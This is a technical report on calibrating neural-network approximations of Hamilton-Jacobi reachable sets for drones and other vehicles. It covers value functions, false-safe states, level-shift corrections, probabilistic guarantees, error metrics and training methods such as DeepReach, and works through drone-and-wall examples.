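# Calibrating learned reachable sets for drones and other autonomous vehicles

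## Reachable sets, learned value functions and what calibration does

Reachability analysis is a branch of control engineering that calculates which situations a moving machine can still escape. *What is Safety Analysis for Autonomous Systems?* introduces the subject with the example of a car driving fast toward an obstacle. Past a certain point, no braking or steering can prevent the crash. The analysis finds that point in advance for every speed and heading. A controller can use this result to let the normal driving program run until the car nears that point, then take over.

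The most general version is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, named after the partial differential equation it solves. It handles nonlinear motion and bounded disturbances such as wind, but the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of variables. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) call this the main challenge in their tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*. For larger systems, engineers therefore train a neural network to approximate the answer. Networks make errors, and some of these errors label a situation safe when failure is unavoidable. Calibration means testing the learned answer against simulated or real runs and correcting it, so that an engineer can quantify how much of it may still be wrong.

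### States, failure and the safe set

A vehicle's state is the list of numbers that describe it at one moment. A drone flying straight at a wall needs only two, its distance from the wall and its speed. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) simulates a quadrotor that needs thirteen, covering position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation. The dynamics are the rule for how the state changes, usually written ẋ = f(x, u), where x is the state, u is the control (thrust, braking, steering) and ẋ is the rate of change of x. A policy is a rule for choosing u given x.

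The failure region contains the states that are failures in themselves, for instance every state in which the drone touches the wall. Many states outside it are already lost. A drone one metre from a wall at 10 m/s has touched nothing yet, and it will hit the wall whatever it does. The backward reachable tube takes in the failure region and all of these lost states: from each of them the vehicle enters the failure region at some moment within a time horizon T, despite the best control available. Mitchell (2007), in *Reach Sets and the Hamilton-Jacobi Equation*, describes them as "doomed to become unsafe". The safe set is everything outside the tube, that is, the states from which some control keeps the vehicle out of the failure region for the whole horizon. (In strict usage a reachable set refers to one particular moment and a tube to all moments up to the horizon, but many authors use "reachable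 set" for either, and for the safe set as well.)

Well outside the tube, the vehicle can apply any control for the time being. At the boundary, it must immediately apply a particular control. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) distinguishes this requirement from the definition of the tube itself.

Some tasks require the vehicle to reach a target as well as stay safe. The reach-avoid set contains the states from which the vehicle can reach the target while meeting its constraints on the way. Suppose a drone is hovering eight metres from a wall with its brake working but its motor controller dead. The drone is safe, but it is outside the reach-avoid set for a landing pad five metres from the wall because it cannot get there.

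### The value function, worked out for a drone and a wall

A yes-or-no answer for each state would be enough to define these sets, but it would be awkward to compute and would give no idea of how close a call was. Hamilton-Jacobi methods use a number instead. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the failure region, negative inside it. Over a run of the vehicle, the smallest l records the closest approach to failure, as *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) explains. The value function V(x) is the best closest approach that any control can achieve from x:

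V(x) = max over controls of [ min over times from 0 to T of l(state at that time) ]

If V(x) is positive, some control keeps the vehicle out of the failure region throughout. If V(x) is zero or negative, the vehicle enters that region even under the best control.

Take a drone d metres from a wall, flying straight at it at v metres per second, with brakes that deliver up to 5 m/s² and no way to turn. A full stop from speed v takes v²/(2 × 5) = v²/10 metres, so the closest approach under full braking is

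V = d − v²/10.

At 10 m/s the drone needs 10 m to stop. At 12 m from the wall the value is 2, because the drone can stop with two metres to spare. At 9 m the value is −1, because the drone is one metre short of the distance it needs. At 5 m/s it needs only 2.5 m to stop.

The same formula also gives the controller. V rises by 1 for each extra metre of distance and falls by v/5 for each extra metre per second of speed. While the drone brakes at u, V changes at the rate −v + (v/5)u, which is negative for every u below 5 and zero at u = 5, so only full braking preserves the margin. In general, the controller uses the gradient of V in place of these two slopes and picks, in each state, the control that makes V rise fastest or fall slowest. When V comes from a trained model, this controller is called the induced policy.

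The formula assumes that the air is still and that the horizon T is long enough for the drone to stop, which takes two seconds at 10 m/s. If T were one second, a drone 8 m from the wall would count as safe because it travels only 7.5 m in that time under full braking, even though it would still be moving at 5 m/s with half a metre left. When there are disturbances, the definition assumes the worst disturbance against the best control. A tailwind that can cancel 1 m/s² of braking changes the value to d − v²/8, so the drone needs 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s.

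A reach-avoid value combines two margins: r(x), which is positive inside the target, and c(x), which is positive while the constraints hold. Each possible arrival time is scored by the smaller of r at that time and the lowest c up to then, and the value is the highest score over all arrival times. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses this form, with a discount on later times, for a race in which one drone tries to overtake another on the way to a gate without entering its rival's downwash. Each drone is described by six numbers, so the state has twelve dimensions.

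Papers use different sign conventions for the value function. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (Choi, Strong and colleagues, 2025) defines both the safe set and the reach-avoid set as the states with positive value, whereas *Reach-Avoid-Stabilize Using Admissible Control Sets* (2025) defines success as a value at or below zero. From here on, a positive value means safe or, in a reach-avoid task, successful, and this report converts results from papers that use the opposite sign.

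### Why grids give out and networks take over

The wall example has a formula for V because the problem is so small. For most vehicles there is no such formula, so the classical solver stores V at the points of a grid over the state space. It starts at the end of the horizon, where V equals l, and steps backward in time, updating each point from its neighbours. The approximation provably converges to the true value as the grid gets finer.

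But the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 101 points per axis, a three-dimensional problem has 101³ points, or about a million, which take up 4 megabytes at four bytes each. Six dimensions require about 10¹² points and 4 terabytes. Ten dimensions require about 10²⁰ points, and some 440 million terabytes just to store the starting values.

Faster hardware raises the limit only a little. Weekly and Bayen's solver for graphics processors is fast enough to run inside a robot's control loop, and handles a four-dimensional pursuit problem with 31 points per axis in 16 milliseconds. With 51 points per axis, it takes 0.22 seconds. That is some thirteen times longer for seven times as many points, because a finer grid also needs shorter time steps. At that speed, the ten-dimensional grid would take over 100,000 years, even if the memory existed and the time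 steps stayed the same. Weekly and Bayen say that their work does not change the exponential growth, and that above four dimensions, learned values and methods that split the problem up remain the appropriate tools.

Splitting the problem can miss unsafe states. For three aircraft, engineers can solve the game for each pair and take the union of the resulting tubes. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) shows that this union is too small because it leaves out states in which an aircraft can escape its pursuer only by flying into the third aircraft. The paper also puts the practical limit of solving directly on a grid at about five dimensions. Coarse grids have reached seven, but with numerical errors that build up quickly.

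Bansal and Tomlin's method, DeepReach, replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time as input and returns an estimate of V. Training penalises the network wherever its output breaks the equation that the true value satisfies. The method doesn't need a point for every combination of coordinates, and its memory use depends on how complicated the value function is, not directly on the number of axes. Training took 16 hours for a three-dimensional problem, 17 for a six-dimensional one, 20 for nine dimensions and 25 for ten. The case for networks rests on these figures, and it is strong. However, the network lacks the grid's convergence guarantee. Bansal and Tomlin concede that it will inevitably make prediction errors, which makes a theoretical safety guarantee hard to provide.

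### False-safe states and the level shift

This report calls the set of states that a learned model marks as safe its claimed set. A false-safe state is in the claimed set but is unsafe, and a false-unsafe state is safe but left out. The papers use conflicting terms for these errors. Givens and colleagues call an unsafe state marked safe a "false negative", while Deglurkar and colleagues call it a "false positive".

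A false-unsafe state reduces the vehicle's room to manoeuvre and makes the safety controller step in early, whereas a false-safe state can lead to the loss of the vehicle. Ordinary training nevertheless penalises the network's errors equally in either direction. On a six-dimensional version of the two-aircraft problem, Givens and colleagues found that DeepReach marked 1.2% of the unsafe states as safe and 0.3% of the safe states as unsafe. Their own training method, which is deliberately biased towards caution, cut the first figure to 0.06% and raised the second to 0.65%.

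Suppose a network has learned the drone's braking problem almost perfectly, except that its value is 0.3 m too high everywhere. It still correctly classifies states whose true value is 5 m or −5 m. It misclassifies only states with true values between −0.3 m and 0, where adding 0.3 m changes the sign. At 10 m/s, these are the states between 9.7 and 10 m from the wall.

| Distance at 10 m/s | True value | Learned value | Claimed safe if learned value > 0 | Claimed safe if learned value > 0.3 |
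|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.0 m | 2.0 | 2.3 | yes, correctly | yes, correctly |
| 10.2 m | 0.2 | 0.5 | yes, correctly | yes, correctly |
| 9.8 m | −0.2 | 0.1 | yes, a false-safe state | no, correctly |
| 9.5 m | −0.5 | −0.2 | no, correctly | no, correctly |

The last column shows the simplest form of calibration, the level shift. The engineer leaves the network unchanged and raises the value a state must exceed to count as safe. Here a shift of 0.3 m corrects the set exactly.

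*Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2022) gives the general rule. The policy value of a state is the induced policy's closest approach to failure when run from that state. It can never be higher than the true value, which belongs to the best possible control. Let δ be the highest learned value among all states from which the induced policy fails. Only states whose learned value exceeds δ are claimed as safe. The policy cannot fail from any of these states, because δ would then have been higher. Each therefore has a positive policy value, and so a positive true value. The argument holds for any network, but a badly trained one produces a large δ and a small claimed set. An overcautious network can produce a negative δ, in which case the correction enlarges the set.

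The weakness of a uniform shift is that it applies the same correction across the whole state space. Suppose the drone's network is exact up to 9.5 m/s and 3 m too high between 9.5 and 10 m/s. The worst failing state then has a learned value of 3, and the shift takes 3 m from the claimed set at every speed, including those where the network was right. Over distances up to 20 m and speeds up to 10 m/s, recovery, the share of the true safe set that the claimed set covers, drops to about 83% because of an error confined to a twentieth of the speeds. Something similar probably happens in larger problems. For three cars avoiding one another, a nine-dimensional system, Lin and Bansal lost 26% of the learned safe set to the correction. A uniform shift also can only replace the set's boundary with another contour of the learned value, and Deglurkar and colleagues found that these contours are a poor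 guide in parts of the state space that training seldom visited.

### Tests, guarantees and the size of the set

Finding δ exactly would require checking every state, so in practice an engineer samples a finite number of states at random, runs the policy from each, and accepts a probabilistic guarantee. Deglurkar and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between the number of samples, the strength of the guarantee and the accuracy of the set.

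The strength of the guarantee has two parts, which are easy to confuse. One is the violation rate ε, an upper bound on the share of the claimed set that is unsafe. For the network whose output is 0.3 m too high everywhere, again over 20 m and 10 m/s, false-safe states make up about 1.6% of the uncorrected claimed set. A guarantee with ε = 2% would therefore hold for that set, but one with ε = 1% would not.

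The second part, β, bounds the probability of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the stated ε does not hold. If the engineer tests 100 random states from that claimed set, there is about one chance in five that all of them miss the bad strip along the boundary. With 1,000 tests, the chance is below one in a million. The confidence is 1 − β, so the complete guarantee is that, with confidence at least 1 − β, no more than a share ε of the claimed set is unsafe.

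Lin and Bansal chose ε = 0.1% and β = 10⁻¹⁶, for which their method needs 75,683 tests in a round that turns up no failure. Under their formula, making ε ten times smaller takes ten times as many tests, while lowering β from 1% to 10⁻¹⁶ takes not quite seven times as many. Because higher confidence takes relatively few extra tests, authors can set β so low that it stops mattering in practice, and the argument is nearly always about ε.

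Calibration also affects how much of the safe set is kept. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) returned to the three cars with a method that tolerates some failed tests but gives a weaker bound. With the number of tests held fixed, they lowered the assured safety level from 99.999% to 99.974%, and the volume they could claim as safe rose from 0.56 to 0.81 of the state space. In terms of ε, the weaker guarantee allows 26 times as many unsafe states. Whether the larger set justifies this depends on where those states lie and how often the vehicle enters them. More tests gave a larger set for the same ε, up to a limit.

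## Finding the true value of a state and measuring the error

A calibration test compares the learned value at a state with a label that records whether the vehicle can actually avoid failure from there. The network returns the value immediately, so most of the work is in producing the label. The tester also has to choose whether the label assumes the best possible controller or the one the vehicle will use.

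### The best value and the policy value

The best possible control achieves the best value, V(x), and the induced policy achieves the policy value, J(x). If there are no disturbances, a two-line proof shows why J can never exceed V:

- V(x) is the largest margin that any control can achieve from x.
- The induced policy is one way of choosing the control, so its margin J(x) cannot be larger.

A successful run therefore proves that its starting state is safe, at least in the simulator, but a failed run may only show that the policy is poor. Suppose the drone's policy brakes at 4 m/s² when 5 m/s² is available. If the drone starts 11 m from the wall at 10 m/s, it needs 12.5 m to stop, so it hits the wall and J is −1.5. Full braking would have stopped it with a metre to spare.

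Lin and Bansal base their guarantee on this inequality. The policy fails from every unsafe state, so if it fails from at most a share ε of the claimed set, at most a share ε of the set is unsafe. The true unsafe share may be much lower.

In practice the two values can differ widely. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, tested one network on a simulated quadrotor and found a way to avoid crashing from 99.3% of the states it classified as safe, but the network's own policy crashed from 13% of them. Park and Tu (2026), in *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, found the reverse with a plain network trained on a 40-dimensional benchmark. Its policy kept 39% of all states safe, about as many as the best method, but the network classified none of them as safe.

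This is possible because the controller uses only the slopes of the learned value, not its level. In the wall example, the policy brakes fully wherever the learned value falls with speed and coasts wherever it rises. Adding 0.3 m to the learned value everywhere doesn't change the slopes, so the policy still brakes perfectly and J equals V. But a small ripple in the learned value can make the policy release the brake in a state that the network classifies correctly.

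If the induced policy will take over in an emergency, tests should use the policy value, because an escape route that only another controller would find doesn't help. The best value is the right one for measuring how much safe space a network has missed.

### Grid solutions and their own errors

For systems with up to about five state variables, an engineer can compute the best value on a grid and read the label from it. After each backward step in time, Weekly and Bayen keep the lower of the old and new values at every grid point, so that the final value reflects a failure at any moment. They also keep the time step short enough that nothing in the solution moves more than three quarters of a cell per step. On a wall grid with 101 points per axis, spaced 0.2 m and 0.1 m/s apart, each step can be at most 0.015 s, so a two-second horizon needs 134 steps.

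The result is still an approximation, and *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) notes that it is not guaranteed to err on the safe side. *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints* (2014) measured the error on a two-dimensional problem whose answer has a formula. On grids with 51 to 301 points per axis, the boundary was off by about a tenth of the grid spacing on average and about half the spacing at worst. If the wall grid behaved the same way, its boundary would be off by 2 cm on average and 10 cm at worst.

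Jang and Xiao used a finer grid to label states of a car with three state variables, with points 0.011 apart in a scene about 2.4 units wide and 128 headings. They checked it by refining the grid, running the resulting controller, and comparing it with another solver, then settled on a tolerance of 0.02. They count a state claimed to be safe as false-safe only if it is unsafe by more than 0.02. Even the grid's own policy crashed in 0.09% of rollouts, because its claimed set extends to the boundary, where small errors in space and time determine whether the car crashes.

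A test misses any error smaller than its tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.3 m, a test of the drone's network would find no false-safe states, because every unsafe state that the network labels safe has a true value between −0.3 m and 0. Readers therefore need to know the tolerance to interpret a report of "no false-safe states".

Some larger problems can be solved with a small grid or a formula. Two aircraft, each with a position and a heading, have six state variables in total, but a collision depends only on their relative position and heading, which take three. Givens and colleagues converted 395,678 random six-dimensional states to relative coordinates and checked them against the three-dimensional solution. The 40-dimensional benchmark, with one uncontrolled "publisher" and 39 controlled "subscribers", splits into simple parts. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for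 Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) used this structure to check networks at 40 and 80 dimensions. Such cases can show whether a training method works with many inputs. They are probably less informative about a vehicle whose variables all interact, because the structure that makes these problems easy to solve may also make them easier to learn.

### Searching for an escape

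Simulation can put a lower bound on the best value even where no grid is possible. For their ten-dimensional quadrotor, Jang and Xiao tried 1,027 control sequences from each test state: 1,024 random ones, each a series of constant commands, and three based on rules of thumb. They included a state in their reference safe set if at least one sequence avoided every obstacle for one second. These controls are open-loop, meaning that each sequence is fixed before the run.

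One successful sequence proves the state safe. If all 1,027 fail, the state may be unsafe, or the search may have missed the few that work. For example, the drone at 10 m/s and 10.01 m from the wall must brake at 4.995 m/s² or more to avoid hitting it. A search over 1,024 constant braking levels, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 5 m/s², would miss this range more than one time in three. Random sequences that vary the braking during the stop miss more often, because every part has to be close to the maximum. Adding a rule of thumb such as "brake fully" solves this case, but there is no such obvious rule for a quadrotor among spheres.

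The reference set is therefore smaller than the true safe set, and the states it lacks are mostly difficult ones near the boundary. A cautious network leaves out many of the same states, so measuring recovery against this reference probably overestimates it. The search also cannot identify false-safe states, because a state that the network labels safe may be safe even if it is outside the reference set.

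A search can also try only the most useful controls. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) tries only combinations of extreme settings, such as full braking or none, and uses the results to train networks for systems with up to 13 state variables. For one vehicle without disturbances, leaving out the intermediate settings can lower the estimated value but not raise it. Feng and colleagues prove that this reduction approaches zero as the time step shrinks.

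### Rollouts, step by step

Both of Lin and Bansal's methods use a single run per test state, under the induced policy:

1. Draw a state at random from the whole state space.
2. Evaluate the network there. If the state is outside the claimed set, discard it and draw again.
3. Simulate the vehicle from that state under the induced policy until the horizon T.
4. Record the smallest margin l along the way. This is the policy value, and the run fails if it is zero or negative.

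The second step, called rejection sampling, is necessary because the claimed set is defined only by a network's outputs, so there is no list or formula from which to draw its members. If the original draws are uniform over the state space, the states that are kept are uniform over the claimed set, as the guarantee requires. For example, the drone state at 9.8 m and 10 m/s is kept, and its run then fails with a policy value of −0.2.

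Discarding states outside the claimed set adds little computing time, nearly all of which goes to the simulations. The drone's claimed set fills 85% of its state space, so most draws are kept. For a 13-dimensional quadrotor flying through a gate, Feng and colleagues' network claimed only 3.7% of the space, so each test would need about 27 draws. The 75,683 tests of Lin and Bansal's method would then need some two million network evaluations. Jang and Xiao measured 16,384 queries in 2 to 4 milliseconds for their own network, and at that speed the evaluations would take about half a second.

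### Horizon, time step, wind and opponents

For pure avoidance, a short horizon makes the labels optimistic because the rollout misses any collision that would happen after it ends, as it did for the drone 8 m from the wall with a one-second horizon. In a reach-avoid task, a short horizon can make the labels pessimistic, because a vehicle that would have arrived just after the deadline counts as a failure.

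The simulator also checks the margin only at intervals. At 10 m/s and one check every 0.1 s, the drone moves a metre between checks, so the simulator can miss a collision with a half-metre pillar. Feng and colleagues suggest checking at finer sub-steps within each control step. They also found that the length of the control step affects how often a policy succeeds. They trained policies with seven different time steps for two cars that must pass each other at a bottleneck, and ran each policy from 20,000 states that are safe by construction. Success peaked at 99.99% with a step of 0.125 s, and fell to 79% at 0.3 s and 82% at 0.025 s. They explain that long steps distort the motion, while short steps let training errors build up over more steps.

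With wind, a successful run no longer proves anything about the worst case. V is the margin under the worst wind, and a run in milder wind can produce a larger one. Suppose the wind can add or remove up to 1 m/s² of braking. At 11 m and 10 m/s the true value is −1.5, because a steady tailwind pushes the drone into the wall. If the simulator instead draws the wind at random every half second, the drone stops in time in about nine runs out of ten. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) used random disturbances like these to check a policy on 4,000 obstacle maps and recorded two failures, both runs that missed an eight-second deadline. Because the disturbances were random, this is good evidence about ordinary conditions but only weak evidence about the worst case.

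Park and Tu instead use the network to choose the disturbance, picking at each moment the one that lowers the learned value fastest. This comes close to the worst case if the network is accurate, but otherwise the simulated wind may blow in a harmless direction. The labels are therefore least reliable in the states where the network is also least reliable. Lin and Bansal left worst-case disturbances to future work.

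Other vehicles raise the same difficulty. In the drone race of Deglurkar and colleagues, the rival follows a fixed feedback controller for 30 steps and does not try to block. A positive label therefore means only that the policy beats that rival, and the policy might lose from the same state to a rival that swerved into its path.

### What to divide by

Recovery and three other ratios summarise the labelled test states. Among rollouts that start from states the model classifies as safe, the collision rate is the share that end in a collision. If "safe" is the positive class, the false positive rate is the share of unsafe states that the model classifies as safe. The false negative rate is the share of safe states that it does not classify as safe, which equals one minus recovery.

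The false-safe states appear in several of these ratios with different denominators. The drone's state space, with distances from 0 to 20 m and speeds from 0 to 10 m/s, has an area of 200, of which 33.3 is unsafe. A network that overestimates the value by 0.3 m everywhere labels all of the safe area and 2.65 of the unsafe area as safe.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Drone and wall |
|---|---|---|---|
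| False-safe share of the claimed set | false-safe states, 2.65 | claimed states, 169.3 | 1.6% |
| False positive rate | false-safe states, 2.65 | unsafe states, 33.3 | 8.0% |
| False-safe share of everything | false-safe states, 2.65 | all states, 200 | 1.3% |
| Recovery | safe states claimed, 166.7 | safe states, 166.7 | 100% |

The collision rate here is also 1.6%, because the policy brakes perfectly and fails only where failure is unavoidable.

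A guarantee with violation rate ε bounds the ratio in the first row. That ratio depends heavily on the region tested, so ε means very little without a description of the region. For the same network and wall, extending the distances to 100 m adds a large area of easy states and lowers the false-safe share of the claimed set to 0.27%. Restricting the test to distances of 7 to 12 m and speeds of 9 to 10 m/s raises it to 9%.

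The false positive rate stays at 8% when the region grows to 100 m, which makes it better for comparing networks across regions. But it is unreliable when there are few unsafe states and undefined when there are none. Feng and colleagues had this problem in their two-car example, where every test state was safe by construction. They compared their method with a version of DeepReach that also learns from simulated runs, and with reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error.

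| Method | Runs that succeeded | Test region claimed | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach variant | 2.5% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.5% | 99.97% | 99.97% | 0% |
| Feng and colleagues | 99.7% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The paper's own policy failed in 286 of 100,000 runs. Because the labels came from rollouts, only those 286 starting states were labeled unsafe. The network had classified all of them as safe, so its false positive rate was 100%. As a share of all the states it classified as safe, the same failures come to 0.29%. The DeepReach variant has a false positive rate of 0% because it classified no states as safe.

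The false negative rates in that table are just as misleading. Reinforcement learning has a rate of 0% because its network classified as safe every state from which its policy succeeded, but those states made up only 3.5% of a region that is entirely safe. When the labels are policy values, a poor policy leaves the network fewer safe states to identify, which makes its false negative rate look excellent.

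The name of a metric can also mislead. Park and Tu report a "precision" that divides the correctly claimed states by all the states their policy keeps safe. Most statisticians call that ratio recall, and use "precision" for the share of claimed states that are correct. *Contract2Reach* (2026) reports false-safe states as a percentage of the claimed set but, like Park and Tu, counts as safe only the states that the network's own controller keeps safe.

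Many papers also report the average error in the value itself, usually relative to the size of the true value. This relative error is only loosely related to how many states a network misclassifies. The drone's network has a relative error of 3.2% but misclassifies 8% of the unsafe states. A network that is exact near the boundary and 3 m too high wherever the true value exceeds 5 m would have a relative error of 25% and misclassify nothing. A lower relative error doesn't always produce a safer controller either. On a two-dimensional drone problem, Park and Tu's method halved the relative error of the strongest competitor, but both controllers kept 57.5% of states safe.

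*HJ-Gauss* (2026) argues that such averages give too much weight to the interior of the set. It proposes reporting a band around the boundary where the method makes no decision, with a guarantee that it classifies every state outside the band correctly. For example, if the error of a drone's network is known never to exceed 0.3 m, states with learned values above 0.3 m are safe, those below −0.3 m are unsafe, and those in between are undetermined.

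## Why learned sets include unsafe states near their boundary

An error in the learned value misclassifies only states whose true value is close to zero, as with the drone's network, whose value was 0.3 m too high everywhere. These states form a band along the boundary, which is wider where the true value changes more slowly. Ten metres from the wall, the 0.3 m error raises the highest speed that looks safe by 0.15 m/s. At 0.4 m from the wall, it raises that speed by 0.65 m/s, from 2 to 2.65 m/s, because the value changes less with speed when the drone is slow.

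The band can also take up a larger share of the claimed set as the number of state variables grows. If the safe set were a ball and the claimed set reached past it by 1% of the radius in every direction, false-safe states would make up 3% of the claimed set in three dimensions and 12% in thirteen. Real safe sets are not balls, and the distance to an obstacle depends on only a few of the variables, so this share probably grows more slowly in practice.

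### What DeepReach trains on

DeepReach has no correct values to copy, except at the very end of the horizon. Bansal and Tomlin train it on an equation that the true value satisfies. Let τ be the time remaining and V(x, τ) the value for that horizon. Without disturbances, the equation is

min{ l(x) − V, H − ∂V/∂τ } = 0, where H = max over u of ∇V · f(x, u),

and the end condition is V(x, 0) = l(x).

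The first term, l(x) − V, can't be negative, because the starting point counts toward the closest approach over a run. In the second term, H is the fastest rate at which any control can raise V as the vehicle moves, and ∂V/∂τ is the rate at which V changes as the horizon grows. If the closest approach still lies ahead, as it does for the drone braking in front of the wall, H and ∂V/∂τ are equal, because under the best control the predicted closest approach stays the same while time runs down. For a drone flying away from the wall, the closest approach is the starting point, so the first term is zero and the second is positive. When there are disturbances, H is computed for the disturbance that lowers V fastest.

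The training loss combines the average absolute value of the left-hand side, taken over 65,000 random states per step, with a weighted penalty for breaking the end condition. Without the penalty, the network could learn a constant value below every l, which also satisfies the equation. Training starts with no time remaining and gradually lengthens the horizon, because values at long horizons depend on those at short ones. The loss contains the slopes of V, so Bansal and Tomlin build the network from sine functions, which represent slopes well. The mean squared error was about ten times as high with the more common ReLU units, whose output consists of straight pieces.

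On the two-aircraft problem in three variables, the trained network misclassified 0.43% of the volume. The loss measures this error only indirectly, through how far the network violates the equation at each point, and small violations add up over the horizon. Givens and colleagues prove that if a network meets the end condition, never exceeds l, and keeps H − ∂V/∂τ at or above −δ everywhere, the learned value exceeds the true one by at most δ times the time remaining. For the drone, a violation of 0.15 m/s could therefore build up to the full 0.3 m over two seconds.

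The training loss does not prevent the network from overestimating the value, which can make unsafe states look safe. Givens and colleagues found that DeepReach overestimated the true value at 34% of states in the three-variable aircraft problem and at 53% in the six-variable version.

### Building the end condition into the network

In the original DeepReach, the end condition is only a penalty. If its weight is too low, the network starts from the wrong obstacle shapes and carries that error back through the whole horizon. Singh, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes*, removed the penalty by writing the value as

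V(x, τ) = l(x) + τ · O(x, τ),

where O is the network's output. At τ = 0 the second term vanishes, so V equals l whatever the network has learned. Engineers call this version ExactBC, short for exact boundary conditions.

Singh and colleagues compared the two versions by the share of the state space that they could still claim after correcting for errors at a 99.99% safety level. The share rose from 62% to 69% for three aircraft avoiding one another, from 44% to 51% for a rolling spoked wheel (a simple model of walking), and from 0.4% to 33% for a rocket that has to reach a small landing zone. The rocket probably gained the most because its target is small, and a slight error in the end condition distorts a small target badly.

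Two learned sets can have similar volumes before correction but leave different amounts of safe space after it. In Singh and colleagues' example of a five-variable robot among obstacles, DeepReach recovered 92% of the volume of the unsafe tube computed on a coarse grid, and ExactBC recovered 95%. After correction, the states classified as safe made up 41% of the state space for DeepReach and 61% for ExactBC. Singh and colleagues suggest that the narrow gaps between obstacles are responsible. A few large errors there hardly change the total volume, but they determine the size of a uniform correction.

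ExactBC fixes the value only at the end of the horizon. At longer horizons O can be positive, which pushes V above l, although no closest approach can be farther from failure than the starting point. Givens and colleagues removed this possibility by letting the network only subtract:

V(x, τ) = l(x) − τ · (a positive number from the network).

On the three-variable aircraft problem, this change alone raised the share of states where the learned value was at or below the true value from 66% to 91%. When the network served as a safety filter, collisions from safe starting states fell from 4.6% of runs to 1.9%. The change adds almost no overhead, so there seems to be little reason to leave it out of an avoidance problem.

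### Too little information near the boundary

Uniform sampling mostly draws states that are easy to classify. Only about 860 of 65,000 random states in the drone's state space fall in the band that the 0.3 m error misclassifies. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) criticises DeepReach for this inefficiency, which makes boundaries harder to resolve as the dynamics and constraints become more complicated.

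Reinforcement learning has a different sampling problem. It trains on the states its own trial runs visit, and as the policy improves, fewer runs come close to failure. The values near the boundary then depend on old data or extrapolation. Deglurkar and colleagues' finding that a learned value's contours are unreliable in seldom-visited regions is consistent with this.

The training process adds to the difficulty caused by rarely visited states. Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that reinforcement learning updates the value, the controller and the simulated disturbance together, so the training targets for each keep changing. Each new value also depends on the network's own estimate for a later state, so errors spread from later states to earlier ones, and the end condition does little to stop them. On a 13-variable quadrotor that had to fly through a gate, the reinforcement-learning method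 they tested marked 68% of the state space as safe, yet its policy succeeded from none of the test states. Feng and colleagues tuned this competing method themselves, so a specialist might have done better, but tuning is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

One remedy is to give the network approximate answers at selected states. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, obtain them from model predictive control, which plans by simulating many possible control sequences and picking the best. From each selected state they:

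1. simulate 100 random variations of a starting control sequence;
2. keep the sequence with the largest closest approach to failure, and vary that one in turn, for ten rounds;
3. use the best result as the label for the state, and label the later states along the same run as well.

A label from a simulated run without disturbances can be too low but, apart from time-step errors, not too high. Random search works poorly over long horizons, so during training the method simulates only the next 0.2 s and uses the network's own value for the rest. As a result, the labels contain some of the network's errors. A final round of training multiplies the penalty for states that the network marks as safe but the label marks as unsafe.

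The training loss combines these labels with the equation. The table gives the share of the state space in each version's calibrated set, with ε = 0.1%. The last row gives the share in the true set. The versions trained on the equation alone already had the exact end condition.

| System | State variables | Equation only | Labels only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone between floor and ceiling | 2, plus a motor setting | 0% | 0% | 24.6% |
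| Quadrotor near a pillar | 13 | 71.3% | 43.0% | 93.7% |
| Race car on a track | 7 | 0% | 0% | 76.1% |
| Publisher and 39 subscribers | 40 | 38.2% | not tested | 97.1% |

For the simple drone in the first row, the true safe set fills 26.2% of the state space, so the combined method lost very little. The network trained on the equation alone marked far too many states as safe, with a mean squared error of 7.81 against 0.009 for the combined method. Its errors extended beyond a thin band at the boundary, even though its training loss was low. The network trained on labels alone produced values close to the true ones, but they were so noisy that calibration removed the entire set, even with about ten million labels. The combined method needed 300 starting states, which took about a second to simulate.

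These labels don't always reduce false-safe states. Givens and colleagues tested MADR, an extension of the method to problems with disturbances. On the two-aircraft problem in three variables, MADR marked 2.7% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 0.2% for DeepReach. In six variables, the figures were 2.0% for MADR and 1.2% for DeepReach. They trained for 15,000 steps, far fewer than in the 2025 experiments, so the comparison may understate how well the labels work after longer training.

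### Training without slopes

Both DeepReach and its label-assisted version depend on the slopes of the network. The 2026 paper by Feng and colleagues shows that the sine-based network produces strong ripples at the gate, where the true value has sharp creases. Their newer method does not use slopes. For each control, such as thrust, it simulates one step at the highest setting and one at the lowest, then compares the network's values at the two resulting states. A separate policy network learns to imitate the setting that leads to the higher value. For disturbances, the method picks the setting that leads to the lower value.

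The method also divides the horizon into short windows and works backward from the end. In each window, it trains the policy and the value, corrects the value against simulated runs, and then freezes both as the starting point for the preceding window. The correction gives extra weight to unsafe states that the value classifies as safe.

In the gate problem, the network marked as safe 0.14% of the states from which its policy failed, compared with 1.95% for the 2025 method and 68% for reinforcement learning. It marked 3.73% of the whole state space as safe, and 3.65% remained after calibration with ε = 1%. These shares are small because gravity makes failure unavoidable from most random starting states. Calibration left nothing of the other two methods' safe sets.

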